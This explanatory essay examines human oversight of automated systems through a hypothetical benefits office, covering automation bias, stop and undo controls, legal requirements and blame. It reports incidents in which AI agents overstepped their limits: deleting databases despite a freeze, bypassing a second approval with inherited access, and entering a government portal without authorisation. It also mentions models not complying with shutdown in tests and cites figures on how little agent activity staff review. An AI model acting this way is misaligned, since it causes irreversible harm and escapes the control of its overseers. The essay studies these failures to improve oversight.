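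The benefits office's weekly audit already gives its caseworkers practice. Each of the twenty caseworkers decides 15 of the audit's 300 random claims, which takes three hours, without seeing the machine's verdict. Because the claims are random, they include ordinary ones, which caseworkers would otherwise forget after months of deciding only difficult referrals. Nobody knows whether 15 claims a week is enough, but the office could find out by comparing a sample of each caseworker's verdicts with considered verdicts every few months.

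### Automation bias

A handback can meet all four conditions and still leave the machine's decision in place because of automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves. People may follow wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it. The crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* who adopted an LLM's suggested labels may have shown this bias, though their tasks were subjective.

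The bias may also have played a part on Air France 447. The flight director, a display that suggests how to steer the plane, disappeared and reappeared several times. Some of its indications were to raise the nose, and the BEA thought they might have led the crew to believe their actions were right.

On some kinds of claim, the machine may be right more often than a caseworker, so following it isn't always a mistake. But the benefits office refers a claim to a caseworker because the machine's assessment is uncertain, and its provisional verdict on that claim deserves much less weight.

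Suppose caseworkers are right on 94% of referred claims when they decide alone, the assessor's provisional verdict is right on 60%, and their errors are independent. They would then disagree on about 41% of these claims, and the caseworkers would be right in most of those disagreements. If the office shows caseworkers the assessor's verdict and they give way in a random half of the disagreements, their accuracy falls from 94% to 77%. Over 800 claims a day, that raises the number of wrong decisions from 48 to 184. If they always give way, accuracy falls to 60%. The office then pays twenty caseworkers to confirm the assessor's verdicts, and its records name a person as the decision-maker.

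Even a diligent caseworker can come to accept a machine's advice too readily. With twelve minutes per claim and more claims waiting, agreeing is quick, while disagreeing may require a written justification. Bainbridge described a deeper conflict, in which an organisation installs a computer because it decides better than people and then asks people to check its decisions. People who follow advice also get no practice working out answers themselves, so the bias towards agreeing can slowly weaken the skill they would need to resist it.

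The office could leave the recommendation out of the handback and send only the evidence, such as the two addresses that don't match. This keeps the useful part of the machine's work, though a selection of evidence can still steer the reader towards one verdict. Alternatively, the caseworker could record her own verdict before seeing the machine's, then look at the claim again if the two differ. That takes more time, and she may still defer to the machine when she looks again, but the record would preserve her first judgment.

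The office can measure how much the recommendation influences caseworkers by hiding it on a random half of the 800 referrals and comparing how often they agree with it in each half. In the example, they would agree with it on about 59% of claims when it was hidden and about 79% when it was shown. With 400 claims in each half, a difference of that size would be clear after one day. To find out whether the recommendation makes their decisions better or worse, the office would also need considered verdicts on some of the claims where seeing it seems to matter.

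## Whether the person has the power to intervene, and who is responsible

A caseworker may see that the machine has wrongly refused a claim and still be unable to pay it, because the payment software accepts only the machine's verdict. For a handback to matter, the person needs some power over the outcome. There are four such powers:

- limiting the machine beforehand, for example with a maximum payment
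- stopping it while it runs
- taking over the work
- undoing what it has done

A person can have the power to stop a system, control it, or undo its actions without having the other two. A train passenger with an emergency brake can stop the train but can't drive it. An office with a backup can restore a deleted file even if it had no chance to stop the deletion.

In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and identified six recurring features of their interfaces. One is a set of rules that the user writes for the agent in advance. Another is the transfer of control, which they divide into interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, and takeover, where the user works directly in the agent's environment or does some of its steps. They don't list undoing as a feature, but they raise it as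 an open question about what should happen after a takeover. They want regulators to require such features because developers could otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure. They didn't test whether users manage to intervene with these features.

### Incidents with AI agents

Evidence of failed interventions comes mainly from incident reports. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, searched two public databases and found 695 incidents in which a deployed agent failed in its dealings with people. In 453 of them, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, which the researchers call low autonomy. In the other 242, the agent made and carried out decisions by itself between contacts with a person. They sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident can belong to several types. Five types concern noticing and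 intervening:

| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 | 38 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 45 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but too late to prevent its effects | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over control failed | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly repair the harm | 22 | 20 |

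All 12 types occurred at both levels of autonomy, so reducing an agent's autonomy doesn't rule out any of them. The clearest contrast is in the third row, where 54 of the 60 incidents involved high autonomy. We would expect this if agents finish consequential steps between check-ins with a person.

The counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail. High-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the two columns partly compare newer systems with older ones. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had passed over and found that 23 qualified, which suggests the search missed about 230 cases in all. None of the 23 required a new failure type.

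Wang and colleagues conclude that a person's ability to intervene depends on how an organisation sets up the agent, not only on the underlying model. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the journalist had been able to restrict it to searching and reporting, the same model would have returned a list.

### Limits set beforehand

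A limit can work while nobody is watching, but only if something other than the agent enforces it. A company founder had told Replit's coding agent not to change anything during a freeze, but it deleted the database his live service relied on. Wang and colleagues explain that an agent weighs a prohibition in its instructions against its other instructions. Amazon had a firmer barrier, because two people had to approve changes to its live systems. But its Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access and bypassed the second approval, taking a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

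Limits on a machine's access matter most when it acts quickly. Another coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds, using an access key the company had obtained to manage web domains. A stop button would hardly have helped, but a key that worked only for domains would have prevented the deletion.

Suppose the benefits office's payment agent sends 20 payments a second. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds to notice an error and 10 more to stop the agent lets 800 payments through. If the payment software blocks the agent after every 100 payments until someone approves the next batch, at most 100 wrong payments go out before a person looks. But 9,000 payments a day would then require 90 approvals, and a supervisor who has seen 89 batches without errors may barely check the next one.

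### Stopping halfway

Stopping an agent isn't always the safest choice. Suppose an agent moves claimants from an old benefit to a new one. For each person, it ends the old payment, sets up the new one and sends a letter. If a supervisor stops it right after it ends the old payment, the claimant has no income until somebody finishes the job. If she stops it one step later, the claimant gets the money but no letter.

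Whether the agent should finish processing the current claimant depends on why she stopped it. It should finish if the letters contain a spelling mistake, but halt immediately if the new payments are going to the wrong bank accounts. Feng and colleagues list similar options for an interrupted agent, which might abort immediately, complete its current step or roll back its recent actions. Engineers can avoid part of the problem by combining the first two steps into a transaction, a group of operations that the database carries out either completely or not at all. Stopping the agent would then always leave the claimant on one benefit or the other.

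The effect of stopping an agent partway through a deletion also depends on what it is deleting and in what order. If it has deleted 400 of 1,000 duplicate files when someone stops it, the other 600 only take up space. If those files were originals that it mistook for duplicates, stopping it saves the remaining 600. But if it deletes claimants' addresses first and their claims afterwards, a stop in between leaves claims that no program can match to an address. Finishing would leave a tidier database but destroy more data, so the best choice is to restore the addresses, provided a backup exists.

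The command also has to reach the agent and take effect. When an agent started deleting emails from the inbox of an alignment director at Meta, she repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues found that when people did regain control, they mostly did so from outside the interaction, through a second device, an administrator or, in the case of a smart speaker playing loud music at 2 a.m., the police. Some AI models have also failed to comply with shutdown instructions in tests, which is another reason to build a stop control that works even when the model doesn't comply.

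### Taking over and undoing

To take over, a person needs access to the work as well as the ability to do it. An engineer who inherits a half-finished database move needs the passwords for both databases, however well she understands the situation. If only the agent's account can change the records, she can stop the move but can't complete or reverse it.

An agent's action can be undone only if it preserved whatever is needed to reverse it. Google's Antigravity agent was supposed to clear one project's temporary files but deleted an entire drive partition, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, while testing a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore her place. She had never used the agent, so she had no control over it.

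The benefits office can cancel a payment scheduled for tomorrow, but once the money has arrived it can only ask for it back. If it held each payment for 24 hours, it could cancel more of them, but everybody would be paid a day later. Reversing a decision also doesn't undo its consequences, so a claimant who is wrongly refused and loses her flat in March won't get it back when she receives a back payment in May.

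### Someone has to notice

A 24-hour hold helps only if someone discovers the error within 24 hours. A machine that starts a handback has already detected a reason for it, such as low confidence, but a person can start one only after someone notices a problem.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't notify the government until 10 September and that the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. The government says OpenAI had known about the breach since August, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. The company says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

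For about two months, neither OpenAI nor the agency could respond to the agent's access, because neither knew about it. For several more weeks, only OpenAI knew and could respond. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that it discovered the access while reviewing older activity after a different incident, and wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Its notice to the agency went to a public inbox, and the agency did not inform the national cybersecurity authority until 15 September. An organisation that runs agents needs a deadline and a named contact for such reports, so that they reach someone who can act on them.

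Staff at AI companies read very little of what the companies' own agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01% of internal agent activity. At Anthropic, automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work) each week, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read at most about one in a million. These are inferences from figures that the companies chose to publish, each using its own measures.

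Reading 50 random transcripts instead would not help much. If agents did something dangerous in one of every 100,000 transcripts, 100 million transcripts would include 1,000 such cases, but a random 50 would have only a 0.05% chance of including one. Companies therefore need automatic monitors to find rare cases, and their staff may never learn of anything the monitors miss. The benefits office is better off because its weekly audit of 300 claims covers 0.6% of the total, which is enough to reveal common errors.

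Companies also have a reason to involve people even less, because each approval they remove speeds up the work. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its agents' sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

### How much the person contributes

Someone who notices an error may only be able to block the result. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from real participation using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. They model the machine as a program that can ask an "oracle", here a person, questions and continue with the answers. A question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results, and halting the program doesn't count as one of those results.

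| Form of involvement | Real questions | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The caseworker can block a refusal but can't replace it with an approval |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer is the result | The caseworker decides a referred claim |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no fixed limit | She corrects the income, has the machine recalculate, then tells it about a lodger and has it check again |

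With trivial monitoring, the program computes the same function whoever is watching. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the program turns the whole problem into one question for the oracle. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can ask a series of questions, each of which can depend on earlier answers.

In this theory, a fixed list of questions adds little because the program could combine them into one question. Combining them would make a large difference to a person, since 20 yes-or-no questions would become a single choice among 1,048,576 options.

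A busy caseworker may still contribute nothing, because the program may require her to enter a sum it could have calculated itself, or collect her judgment without using it. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify from outside how much a person's answers affect the result.

They argue that involved interaction has the most potential for safety, because the person can bring in her own values and catch errors before the machine builds on them. This argument is theoretical, and they have no experiment comparing the three forms. They also note that more rounds leave more room for fatigue and accumulated bias. On an ordinary claim, a caseworker who decides once from the evidence may do better than one who goes back and forth with the assessor six times.

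The type of role a person has doesn't guarantee that they can carry it out. Chiodo and colleagues classify the fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in 2019 as endpoint action, because staff had to confirm a fire before anyone called the fire brigade. The alarm message didn't specify where the fire was, and the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call.

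### What the law requires

European law requires more than having a person watch an automated system. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows exceptions, for instance if a law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. A benefits office in the EU would need such an exception to refuse a claim without a caseworker considering it.

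Adding a human signature doesn't necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the arrangement as what they call trivial monitoring, because the lender's employee seemed to make the final decision but considered nothing except the score. Official guidelines from 2018 had already called for meaningful oversight.

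Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state. A stop button would arguably fail this requirement if pressing it left claimants with neither the old benefit nor the new one.

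These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Chiodo and colleagues criticise both laws for not specifying which form of involvement satisfies them. In high-stakes cases, they would require at least endpoint action and ideally involved interaction. They also find the demands on the overseer unrealistic. The AI Act expects human oversight to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but someone who receives only a credit score can't tell whether it violates anybody's rights.

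Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is in control. If the car issues a transition demand, this protection lasts until the time allowed for taking over runs out. After that, she is liable as a driver again, even if she hasn't touched the wheel. How fair this is depends on how noticeable the warning is and whether she has enough time to respond. If she doesn't take over, UN Regulation 157 requires the car to bring itself to a stop.

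### Twelve false assumptions

Rules of this kind rest on beliefs about what a human overseer can do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, has listed twelve of these beliefs that can be misleading. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sorts them into three groups and illustrates each with a case:

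| Group | Assumption | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will operate only under expected conditions | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| Technology | It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Interaction | Automation doesn't influence human judgment | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI tool made wrong suggestions |
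| Interaction | A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a program's estimate of the risk of reoffending |
| Interaction | Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm behind UK exam grades in 2020 |
| Interaction | People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down |
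| Interaction | Operators have the means to override the system | Advisers in Polish job centres lacked time, training and clear rules |
| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose treatments less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation |
| Interaction | Oversight makes up for a system's defects | Many doctors couldn't confidently challenge IBM Watson's advice on cancer treatment |
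| People | Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in interpreting a risk score for domestic violence |
| People | They are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was looking at her phone before a fatal crash |
| People | They have the right intentions | Australian officials processed welfare debt notices under targets that rewarded volume |

The cases are illustrations, and some fit loosely. The exam regulator's advisory group, for example, wasn't reviewing individual grades, so its lack of power is weak evidence about operators who decide cases. Several of the assumptions also hold sometimes, though they are false as general rules. A person can sometimes catch a defective system's errors, but an organisation shouldn't deploy such a system in the hope that someone will. The EDPS adds that its document offers no legal interpretation.

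The Polish and Australian cases matter most for a benefits office, because inspecting the software would have missed both problems. The Polish advisers had formal authority to change the program's classification of a job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes. In the Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, staff could have overridden the automated debt notices, but management wanted speed.

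A workload target can limit overrides even when no rule does. Suppose the benefits office shows its caseworkers the machine's provisional verdict and expects 40 decisions in an eight-hour day. Agreeing takes six minutes, while overriding takes 30 because the caseworker has to write a justification. She can override at most ten verdicts and still meet the target. In the earlier example, a caseworker deciding alone would disagree with the assessor on about 41% of referred claims, or 16 out of 40. To meet the target, she has to accept at least six verdicts she thinks are wrong.

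The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. The EDPS also cites an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, which suggests that the overseer's intentions depend heavily on the employer. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

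### Control and blame

The Uber crash on the EDPS list also led to a well-known dispute about responsibility. In March 2018, the self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Chiodo and colleagues recount that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but repeatedly misclassified her. It warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. Investigators found that Uber had a poor safety culture, but only the driver faced criminal liability.

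The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision and protects the people inside. The argument is that blame is fair only if the person could have acted differently, which takes power, information and time. Blaming an overseer who had none of these also gives the company less reason to fix the system.

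The Uber case supports only part of this argument. The driver's job was to watch the road, but she had been looking down for about the last six seconds before the crash. If she had been watching, she might have had several seconds to brake. However, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of her, and people rarely stay attentive under such conditions. She had some control, but Uber's design made her less likely to use it.

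The reply to Elish is that somebody must remain answerable. If nobody were responsible for decisions that humans don't control, an office could escape responsibility by automating more of them. A claimant who lost her flat after a wrong refusal would be told only that the decision was automated. She needs someone who is obliged to explain the decision, correct it and compensate her.

These positions are compatible, because an organisation can be answerable for a decision even when no individual is to blame. The benefits office chose the assessor, the confidence threshold and the twelve minutes allowed per claim. It can be answerable for a wrong refusal without proof that a caseworker was careless. The caseworker deserves blame only for what she could reasonably have done differently, such as opening a file she had time to read.

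Making the organisation answerable also avoids a difficulty that Chiodo and colleagues describe. The more a person and a machine influence each other, the harder it is to trace an error to either, because every answer changes the next question. Blame is easiest to assign when a person makes one decision at the end, even though she may have little influence on how the machine reached its result. An office that wants a clear culprit therefore has a reason to give its caseworkers less influence. It no longer has that reason if the office is held responsible for the result in any case.

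Several organisations may share responsibility, for example the office, the developer of the assessor and the supplier of a program that summarises files. For such cases, Chiodo and colleagues point to British lawsuits about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. The victims had worked for several employers, and nobody could establish whose fibres had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the risk it had added, so one that accounted for 30% of the exposure paid 30% of the damages. Parliament changed the rule for mesothelioma that same year, so a victim can now claim the full amount from any one responsible employer, which can then recover shares from the others.

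For a claimant, the difference can be large. Suppose she is owed 5,000 in damages and the developer, now bankrupt, was responsible for 40% of the risk. Under the proportional rule she gets 3,000. Under Parliament's rule she gets 5,000 from the office, which bears the developer's share. The proportional rule also requires a way to measure each share. A court can count the years someone worked for an employer, but it has no similar way to measure how much a misleading summary contributed to a caseworker's mistake.
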